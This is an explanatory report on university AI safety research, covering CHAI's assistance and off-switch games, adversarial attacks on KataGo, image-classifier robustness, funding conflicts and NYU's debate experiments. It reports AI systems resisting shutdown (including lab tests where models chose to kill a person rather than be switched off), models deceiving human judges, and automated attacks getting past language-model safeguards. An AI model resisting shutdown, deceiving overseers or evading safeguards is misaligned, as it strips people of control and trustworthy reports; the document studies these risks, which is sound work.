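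The engineers did work that doctoral students have little incentive to do, since students need papers and maintaining a shared code library earns them few. Open Philanthropy funded the engineers after conversations with professors and students convinced it that the centre could make more progress with engineers on staff. It also gave BERI money to buy computing for the cluster and to hire someone part-time to maintain it. Open Philanthropy first gave $500,000 for the internships, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* shows that it later more than doubled the amount.

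Other universities wanted the same service, and at the start of 2024 BERI was working with 37 research groups. A drawback of the arrangement is that the people a centre relies on may work for an organisation that the university doesn't control. BERI and CHAI also had close ties. CHAI lists Critch, who founded BERI, as a part-time research scientist, and BERI was set up to help CHAI.

### Assistance games

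Most AI systems pursue a fixed objective that never quite matches what people want. Russell's alternative is the assistance game, in which a machine tries to give a person what she wants but does not initially know what that is.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, set out the mathematics with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, the person and the machine share one reward, *R*(*s*, *h*, *m*; *θ*), where *s* is the situation, *h* is the person's action, *m* is the machine's action, and *θ* stands for what the person wants. Both try to maximise the total reward over time, but only the person knows *θ*.

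The machine starts with a probability for each possible *θ* and updates it by Bayes' rule, so that *P*(*θ* | *h*) is proportional to *P*(*h* | *θ*) × *P*(*θ*). Suppose an assistant program is tidying Maria's files and assigns equal probability to her wanting her old drafts kept or deleted. Then she takes one out of the bin. She would do that with probability 0.9 if she wanted the drafts kept, and 0.1 if she wanted them gone, perhaps because she clicked on the wrong file. The program should now assign probability 0.9 to her wanting them kept, and it should stop deleting them even though nobody told it to.

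Maria can also teach on purpose, for example by rescuing a draft while the program observes her. Jaime Fernández Fisac, another Berkeley doctoral student, worked with Hadfield-Menell, Griffiths, Dragan and others on a version in which the person acts partly to instruct the machine, and the machine interprets her actions accordingly. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, their results suggest that this makes robots better collaborators.

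### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and his supervisors asked whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason. In their off-switch game, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person allow it or switch the machine off.

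Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The person knows which it is.

| The machine's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the person decide is worth 6 because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The machine leaves the off switch alone because her decision gives it useful information, so it does not need a rule telling it to obey.

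The same holds for any set of possible values. Let *U* be the value of the action to the person. Acting is worth E[*U*], switching off is worth 0, and deferring to her is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. Deferring is never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

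The advantage of deferring disappears when the machine is certain, whether or not its certainty is justified. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 100%, acting and deferring are both worth 10, and even a tiny drawback to asking, such as a minute's delay, makes acting the better choice.

Deference can also fail if the person makes mistakes. Let *p* be the machine's probability that the action is good, and suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, which simplifies to 10(*p* − *e*), while acting is worth 20*p* − 10. Deferring beats acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the machine's probability that the action is bad. With *p* at 0.6, the machine defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. With *p* at 0.95, it overrides a person who errs 10% of the time, because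 acting is worth 9 and deferring only 8.5.

The machine is right to override her if its estimates are correct. Letting a toddler decide whether to cross the road isn't respectful. But a machine that wrongly rated adults' judgment as no better than a toddler's would do the same calculation and override them too.

### Objections and replies

Most of the published objections concern the source of the machine's numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls one the problem of fully updated deference. As a machine learns about people, its uncertainty shrinks until it has nothing more to learn from them and no reason to defer. The usual reply is that a machine that has really learned what people want will do it, so it no longer needs the off switch.

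This reply works only if the machine has learned the right thing. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed cases in which programmers had made an error in the range of goals the machine considers possible. If the true goal is outside that range, the machine can become confident of a wrong one and ignore an order to shut down. A broader range makes this less likely, but nobody knows how to list everything people might care about. Carey argued for systems that obey a shutdown order as long as one small module, which programmers have checked, works properly. That seems more realistic to verify than a complete theory of human preferences.

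A wrong model of the person does similar damage. Suppose the machine is 80% sure that its action is good, and it believes that the person decides wrongly 30% of the time when she never does. It values acting at 6 and deferring at 5, so it acts, although deferring would have been worth 8. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, a 2022 post by two of CHAI's own researchers, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, makes this kind of objection.

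People may also have less information than the machine. In the original game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth, but a manager approving an AI agent's software update may not have read the code. Andrew Garber, Russell and colleagues studied this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off. They also found that letting the two communicate a little can make the machine defer less often. The philosopher Sven Neth added in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that a machine might not value learning in the way the proof requires, or might not expect the person's choice to reveal what she prefers.

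The theorem holds under its assumptions, but these objections show that uncertainty alone is a weak safeguard, because the machine also needs a good model of people and will use that model to decide when to trust them.

A more practical difficulty is that companies do not build chatbots this way. Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR, in *TI pioneer*, that AI which is never entirely certain of its goal would also be less prone to flattery. For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny examples. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley went further in 2025 with AssistanceZero, a program that helps people build houses in Minecraft. It has to guess what the player is building from more than 10^400 possibilities, and it reduced the number of actions players needed to finish. This is progress, but a Minecraft house is much easier to specify than what a person wants from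 an assistant with access to their bank account.

The centre's researchers have also tested a simpler version of the idea, in which a system asks for help when it is unsure. In a 2024 study, Tu Trinh, Ben Plaut, Khanh Nguyen and Mohamad Danesh examined agents that had learned the wrong goal in training. Asking for help mostly fixed the problem, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *CHAI News & Research Updates*.

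Russell now sees the off-switch problem in actual systems. In Sinha's Indian Express interview with him, *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, Russell pointed to laboratory tests in which AI systems chose to kill a person rather than switch themselves off. He attributes this to a desire to survive that the systems picked up by imitating people. If so, the cause differs from that in the off-switch game, where the machine resists only because it has a job to finish. Making a model less certain about its job would not obviously remove an urge to survive copied from human writing.

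### Beating superhuman Go programs

The centre's best-known experiment is about robustness in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. Go programs have beaten the best human players since 2016, and KataGo, which is free to download, is among the strongest.

Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The program learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo. The first version of the attack, from 2022, won by getting KataGo to pass too early under a scoring rule made for computers. Go players objected that any human referee would have given KataGo the game.

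The team then found an attack that also wins under ordinary rules. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo plays as though the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. A beginner would see the danger, and the attacking program is so weak at normal Go that human amateurs beat it easily.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (ICML 2023) reported that the attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never trained against. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (2023) called it "a silly strategy that no human would fall for." People can learn the attack too, and Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur player on the team, won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

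KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with these rings to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others in 2024 and trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions taken from the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo against successive attackers | 81% |
| A new Go program with a different kind of neural network | 78% |

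The defences helped against known attacks, but the new attackers mostly found another way to exploit rings. This is discouraging because Go ought to be an easy case. Unlike a chatbot, a Go program works under fixed rules, both sides can see the whole board, and the program is far better than any person at the task it trained for.

The result shows that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail completely against an opponent who knows its weakness. It doesn't show that every AI system has a weakness this serious, and a lost game of Go harms nobody. Because such failures are possible, Russell wants proofs that systems are safe and considers good test scores insufficient. Nobody has such a proof for a program like KataGo, let alone for a large language model.

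Berkeley shares the credit for this work with MIT, where Wang was a doctoral student, and FAR.AI, where much of the research on defences took place. Gleave had co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit, and was leaving Berkeley to run it.

### Papers, graduates and professors on leave

In the year to April 2023 the centre's student researchers published 32 papers, according to Russell. Their subjects included recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, and cooperation among several agents. The number may be slightly too high, because the report lists the Go paper twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper.

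Four students finished doctorates that year. Gleave went to FAR.AI, Michael Dennis to DeepMind, Andrea Bajcsy to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon, and Paria Rashidinejad to a postdoc at Berkeley. Although the centre had millions of dollars, it took on only two new graduate students and three postdocs in the same period.

Russell spent much of the year on policy and public speaking. According to his report, he helped get recommender systems classed as "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act. The draft before the European Parliament in 2023 included that classification, but the final law left it out.

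The Center for Human-Compatible AI's alumni list includes 15 former doctoral students. Five went to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and five to safety organisations or fellowship programmes, among them Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Two went to other companies, and three became professors: Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, Fisac at Princeton and Hadfield-Menell at MIT. The list is incomplete, since Bajcsy is missing, but it suggests that more of the centre's doctoral students have gone to companies and non-profits than to universities.

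Whether this counts as success depends on which of the foundation's goals is considered. The foundation wanted more people to work on AI safety, and Rohin Shah is a good example. He began his doctorate on a different subject, became convinced that safety mattered, joined the centre in his fourth year, and now works on safety at Google DeepMind. The foundation also wanted to secure the subject's place within academic machine learning, and three or four new professors in a decade is a modest contribution to that. Some of the alumni would probably have gone into safety research without the centre, but it is hard to say how many.

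Professors at the centre have also taken posts elsewhere. Dragan is on leave at Google DeepMind, where she is director of AI safety and alignment. The $775,000 gift to her lab makes sense, because students still need paying when their supervisor is away, but it meant that a charity was supporting a group whose leader also had a senior post at one of the largest AI companies. Griffiths has moved to Princeton but remains on the centre's faculty list.

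### The centre in 2026

CHAI is still active. It invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to a four-day retreat on the Californian coast in June, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). The call for posters covered assistance games and formal verification alongside interpretability, safeguards for language models and AI governance.

The research has also broadened. In June 2026 CHAI listed ten mentors for its interns. Mark Bedaywi works on machines that start out unsure of a user's preferences, and Karim Abdel Sadek on better ways to infer what people want. Plaut trains agents to notice unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. Others study the geometry of what neural networks learn, missing data in healthcare, or how recommender systems affect political conflict. Russell's original idea is now one line of work among several,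 which is good for a research centre but makes it harder to say what CHAI's projects have in common.

The centre now publishes less about itself. In March 2026 the newest item on its news page was a year old, so its researchers' papers are a better source on its current work. Russell remains prominent. He founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and journalists still ask for his opinion when something goes wrong at an AI company. When OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found the model deceptive, he told a reporter, "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

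## Robustness research at MIT and Carnegie Mellon

Russell wants proofs that AI systems are safe. Researchers have such proofs for only a few kinds of system, including image classifiers, and the proofs for classifiers cover only very small changes to a picture. In 2017, a group at MIT published what became the standard way of training a classifier to withstand such changes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon worked out the best-known proof in 2019.

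The MIT researchers had self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection in mind, and they borrowed their mathematics from robust optimisation, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. Neither they nor the Carnegie Mellon group started from worries about advanced AI, and the leaders of both groups took senior safety posts at OpenAI only later. Public agencies and companies paid for the research.

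### Training on the worst case

A classifier learns by lowering its loss, a number that is high when the model gives a wrong answer. In ordinary training, researchers adjust the model's parameters until the average loss on the training images is low. Aleksander Madry (Mądry in the Polish spelling) and four colleagues at MIT used the worst altered version of each image instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as one formula:

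min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *θ* the model's parameters. The attacker adds to the image whichever change *δ* from an allowed set *S* makes the loss *L* highest. The trainer then picks the parameters that minimize the average (E) of this worst-case loss over all the images.

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on a photograph of a cat and 4.0 on the worst altered version of it, while model B has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training favours A, which has the lower loss on the original photograph, while adversarial training favours B, which has the lower loss on the worst altered version. B is slightly worse on the original, a drawback robust models usually have.

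The group ran many of its experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker could change every value by up to 8. For each training image, the procedure was:

1. Change every colour value by a random amount within the limit.
2. Work out for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it 2 levels in that direction.
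3. If a value is now more than 8 levels from the original, bring it back to 8.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each value has had seven moves.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to lower its loss on the altered image, keeping the original label.

Steps 1 to 4 make up the attack, known as projected gradient descent. They add seven calculations to each adjustment of the model, so training takes roughly eight times as much computing as usual.

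Step 5 relies on Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. Under the theorem's conditions, an adjustment that lowers the loss at the worst point also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate worst point, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

The group also had to show that the attack was strong enough. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around a single image and found the final losses were nearly the same. Based on their experiments, they conjectured that other attacks that also relied on the slope of the loss would probably not do much better.

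Training against a weaker attack was not enough. Networks trained against a one-step attack that made large changes to images learned to recognise that attack's images but had no resistance to the seven-step version. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against the strong attack put every image in the same class.

The best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack in the tests. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images. On MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, the best network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack. The group wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach", published its code, and invited other researchers to break the networks.

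### A proof by majority vote

Adversarial training can't show that a model is safe from an attack nobody has tried yet. By 2019 other researchers had broken many defences that had looked good in their inventors' tests. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offered a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance of the original input.

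Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and has an existing classifier label them. It then returns the most common label. An attacker's small change to the image has little effect on the label counts because the noise is much larger than the change.

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If the winning label has probability *p*A and the runner-up has probability *p*B, no change smaller than the radius *R* can alter the result:

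*R* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With *σ* at 0.5, *p*A at 0.9 and *p*B at 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

To measure the size of a change, the researchers put colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, squared the change to each value, added up the squares and took the square root. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change one value by up to 163 of the 255 levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each.

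The proof is based on the classifier that would be easiest to fool, given the vote. With two labels, this classifier divides the possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size *d* then reduces the winner's share from *p*A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/*σ*). In the example, a change of 0.3 could cut the share from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 could cut it to 50%, where the label is about to flip. With any other classifier that has the same vote, the winner would keep at least as large a share.

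Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method before Carnegie Mellon's work on it, and used it to certify a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon contributed the exact radius and proved that nobody can guarantee a larger one from the vote alone.

In practice, nobody can calculate the vote exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. With *σ* at 0.5, the largest radius they can certify is about 1.9, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise.

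| Radius | Correct and certified on ImageNet | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These numbers were impressive in 2019 because other kinds of proof did not work on networks of this size. But a radius of 0.5 is tiny if the attacker spreads the change over a whole picture. An ImageNet picture usually has about 150,000 colour values, and changing each by a third of one level reaches that radius.

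### The leaderboard since 2017

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking uses the same limit of 8 levels as the MIT experiments. The table shows the best result from each year's papers, as listed in April 2026. No paper from 2022 beat the 2021 record.

| Year of paper | Best accuracy under attack | Same model on unaltered images |
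|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The 2018 entry is the MIT method, which was released as a preprint in 2017 and published at ICLR in 2018. It now ranks 79th, but its score under much tougher testing is less than two points below what Mądry and colleagues reported, which is rare for a defence of that age. Two other entries, from papers accepted at ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020, score below 0.3%, barely above the 0% of an undefended model.

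Most of the later gains came from refining adversarial training with larger networks and many more images. The leading entry comes from Bartoldson and colleagues at a US government laboratory, who added 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still showed it in first place when listing the rankings of the models it tested. The April list has no entries from 2025 or 2026. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest in small images once chatbots became the more urgent problem.

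Even the best model misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the highest accuracy under attack is 42.66%, from a 2023 paper.

Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images, but estimates of how many more depend on the comparison. The leader is only 1.1 points below the undefended model on the same leaderboard. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with the best ordinary classifiers and found much larger gaps. The ten most robust models are behind by an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 points on ImageNet, partly because the best ordinary classifiers use better designs. When Bunzel matched the designs on ImageNet, the average gap over all 30 robust models was 8.5 points. That is probably the fairest estimate of how much accuracy robust models lose, and the loss is too large for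 many commercial uses.

A high score is also weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. An attacker who tapes a printed pattern onto an object isn't bound by the usual test's limit of 8 levels per colour value. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the leaderboard's models with several ways of measuring the attacker's change and found worst-case failures that the usual test had missed.

### What researchers can prove in 2026

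Proven robustness is still lower than the robustness measured in experiments. One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from 2020, has a proven accuracy of 32.24% under changes of up to 8 levels, less than half the leading model's tested accuracy. It also classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. New attacks of this kind may lower the leading model's figure but cannot lower the proven one.

Randomized smoothing remains in use, and much of the recent work tries to reduce the computation it requires. The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation. Its inventors report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification nearly ten times as fast. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also addresses the amount of computation, and still builds on the 2019 radius.

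Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), another group at Carnegie Mellon, avoid sampling in *LipNeXt* by limiting how much the network's output can change when its input changes. If the output can change by at most *K* times the change to the input, and the output for an image is 0.8 above the point where the label flips, then no change to the image smaller than 0.8/*K* can flip the label.

*K* is hard to keep small. In a network of ten layers that could each double a change, the bound on *K* is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the guaranteed radius is less than 0.001. Hu and colleagues use layers that never enlarge a change, so *K* stays at 1. Kolter's group had worked on layers of this type in 2021, but most networks that used them had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues' networks have one to two billion, and on ImageNet they improve on earlier networks of the same kind by up to 8% at a radius of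 1. Their guarantee also does not carry smoothing's 0.1% chance of error.

This work on images does not carry over easily to chatbots. A slightly altered picture looks the same, so researchers can agree that its label should not change. Text has no comparable measure of a small change, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and someone trying to get round a chatbot's safeguards can write anything. Researchers can still search automatically for inputs that make a model fail, as the MIT group did with images, and in 2023 Kolter's team showed that this kind of search could get past the safeguards of large language models. Defences for AI agents face the same problem, as does KataGo, which kept losing to new attackers after its developers had fixed the old weakness.

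### Public, corporate and defence money

The MIT paper acknowledges grants from the National Science Foundation, Google fellowships and a Sloan Foundation fellowship. At Carnegie Mellon, Cohen had a grant from the Bosch Center for AI, where Kolter also worked. Bosch is an engineering firm that supplies carmakers, and it has an obvious use for image classifiers that are hard to fool.

Defence funding increased with GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. To explain the programme, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car whose software mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences were designed for particular attacks, and the agency wanted ones that would work more broadly. It announced the programme in February 2019, the month Cohen and colleagues released their paper, so GARD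 can't have funded either of the methods described above.

In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA planned several awards in one technical area and a single award in another, and was prepared to use procurement contracts as well as grants. One team came from Intel and Georgia Tech. Intel described a four-year, multimillion-dollar project with itself as the prime contractor, so Georgia Tech worked under Intel.

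Much of the resulting work is public. DARPA (2021) released a testbed, datasets and software for evaluating defences, which any university group could use. The agency also passed defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). A military funder has its own reasons for wanting robust AI, since classifiers that are hard to fool are as useful in weapons as they are in cars.

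### Madry at OpenAI

In July 2024, OpenAI moved Madry to another job from Preparedness, the catastrophic-risk team he had set up. Palazzolo was the first to report the move, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

Madry's new job was on AI reasoning, and OpenAI said he would still work on safety, according to NBC Connecticut. Less than a week later, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive, with questions about how the company handled safety. Altman posted that Madry was working on a "very important research project", ThePrint reported in *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why Madry had to stop leading a safety team to do it.

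When Madry left OpenAI for a few months in 2026, he planned a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*. His leave from MIT also applied to his role as director of its Center for Deployable Machine Learning. The professor behind MIT's best-known robustness work has spent about three years away from the university, working on other subjects for much of that time.

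### Kolter's four roles

Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 while remaining at Carnegie Mellon. Datadog's profile *Zico Kolter* lists his current roles as head of the university's Machine Learning Department, OpenAI board member, co-founder and chief technical adviser of the security start-up Gray Swan AI, and chief expert at Bosch.

He chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the company from releasing a model and had four members at the time of his interview in Fortune (2025). Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, he has sat on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and attended the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI standards for the US government, to the committee.

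These roles can conflict. Kolter's research group looks for weaknesses in language models, and OpenAI sells some of the most widely used models. A professor on its board might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the company, and even if he never did, outsiders could reasonably wonder whether he had held something back. As a co-founder of Gray Swan, Kolter stands to gain when AI companies spend more on security, while his committee can require OpenAI to reduce risks before a release. He also leads a department whose students may want jobs at OpenAI.

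The best defence of the arrangement is that the committee needs someone who knows how models fail, and few such people have no ties to AI companies. His interests are also public, since OpenAI named his positions at Bosch and Gray Swan when it announced his appointment. Under the restructuring agreements, directors making safety decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission, which should protect the committee from commercial pressure.

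There is also some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had delayed model releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, counts this as limited evidence that the non-profit is trying to do its job, an assessment that carries some weight because it comes from critics. But the delays are hard to judge without knowing how long they lasted and what changed in the meantime.

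Disclosure lets outsiders watch for a conflict but doesn't remove it. Kolter could avoid much of the financial conflict by stepping aside whenever the committee discusses something that affects Gray Swan. The conflict with his university research is harder to avoid, because almost anything his group finds out about attacks on language models could matter to OpenAI.

Carnegie Mellon would have to be willing to question the arrangement, but it has an interest in the prestige. Its announcement describes Kolter's research in nearly the same words as OpenAI's, including the claim that he developed "the first methods" for deep-learning models with guaranteed robustness. Kolter's 2019 paper is more modest, citing another group's 2018 work on such guarantees alongside his.

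## New York University's Alignment Research Group

Sam Bowman, a professor of linguistics, data science and computer science who studied language models, founded New York University's Alignment Research Group in 2022 while on sabbatical at Anthropic. About a dozen researchers joined him at the start. Members of the group tested whether people can judge answers from experts who know more than they do, and wrote GPQA, a set of science questions that AI companies later used to compare their models.

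### From language processing to alignment

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, were playing down their field's successes in reaction to hype. He thought this hurt their credibility and left them unprepared for more powerful systems. Bowman presented the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, as an attempt to introduce his colleagues to AI risk. Most he had talked to at conferences either didn't know the arguments or didn't see what they had to do with language models.

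In his founding post on NYU's website, Bowman wrote that models had matched people on most of the benchmarks that researchers took seriously in 2018 or 2019, and that some important abilities had appeared by accident. OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, could pick up a new task from a few examples, though nobody had designed it to. Bowman thought another decade or so at this pace could plausibly bring human-like performance on most language use, reasoning and planning. He wrote that a government could then assign the equivalent of a personal censor to every citizen, and that a system with goals its owners couldn't check might deceive them or resist being switched off.

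In one of his examples, developers train a model to be truthful by rewarding answers they approve of. Current models would probably learn to try to tell the truth. A model that understood its situation better might instead learn to repeat whatever its developers believe, since that earns the same reward.

Bowman estimated that a couple of hundred people were working on such problems, with about a thousandth of the funding that went into speeding up AI progress. He chose alignment because many of its open problems looked like language-processing research, which he and his students already knew how to do. He had met some of these ideas through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but he didn't think the movement had any special claim on them.

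The new NYU Alignment Research Group overlaps with the university's Machine Learning for Language group, its CILVR lab, the Center for Data Science and the linguistics department. It was not a separate institution. Bowman described university labs as mostly names for groups of people within existing departments, and he meant this one to signal a shared commitment.

The group's funding also came from a mix of sources. Bowman's older NYU page lists support from the National Science Foundation, Google and Open Philanthropy for collecting data, which meant paying people to write and answer questions. Open Philanthropy also recommended $40,000 over three years for an alignment dataset, which it paid through BERI, the charity that hires staff for Berkeley's centre. Later work used money from Eric and Wendy Schmidt and free access to OpenAI's models. A grant for language-processing research could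 help pay for alignment research because both kinds of research needed people to read texts and answer questions about them.

### Why oversight gets harder

AI companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of the chatbots' answers. If a rater can't find the mistake in a model's proof, the rater rewards it anyway, and the model learns to sound right. Researchers in scalable oversight want methods that catch such mistakes and keep working as models improve.

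In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. Suppose one copy claims that an 80-page lease lets a tenant leave after six months, and the other points to a clause that requires twelve. The judge can read that clause without reading the rest of the lease. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

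Testing debate requires a judge who knows less than the debaters and a researcher who knows the right answer. The NYU researchers met both conditions by asking questions about a text that the judge hadn't read.

The group's first debate experiments did not make people more accurate at answering questions. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022).

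### The 2023 debate experiment

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tried again with better debaters and longer debates. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team.

In each debate, two debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only a question about it and two possible answers. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. Each debater defended one answer and could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story. After each round, the judge could ask questions. The judge also gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

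The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is how many times the judge continued the debate. After continuing twice, a judge who was 90% sure of the right answer scored −0.25, and one who was 90% sure of the wrong answer scored −3.42. A judge who immediately declared both answers equally likely scored −1. Given the small penalty for continuing, another round made sense only if the judge expected to learn something from it.

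For comparison, the team used a format it called consultancy, in which the judge talked to a single expert who had a 50% chance of being told to defend the wrong answer. This imitates the worst case of training on human ratings, when the rater can't tell true answers from false ones. The team also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but the judges were always human.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Judge's average score |
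|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Only the judges of human debates scored higher on average than −1, the score for giving up at the start. They also took fewer rounds, 2.7 compared with 4.0 for human consultancy, and saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Their accuracy was not far below 92.5%, which the team considered the practical maximum because some questions were ambiguous.

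Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right in 87% of the sessions in which it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of those in which it defended the right one. GPT-4 consultancy therefore looked good mainly because the model was bad at deception, so the result offers little reassurance about more capable models.

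Michael and colleagues also studied the judges' mistakes. In 52% of the wrong judgments in human consultancy, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong judgments in human debate, the honest debater missed useful evidence. They concluded that more skilled experts should make debate better and consultancy worse. That is plausible, but each format produced only about 25 mistakes, and dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

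The main result, a ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy, is also less secure than it looks. It barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, so the mix of participants differed between the two. Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team.

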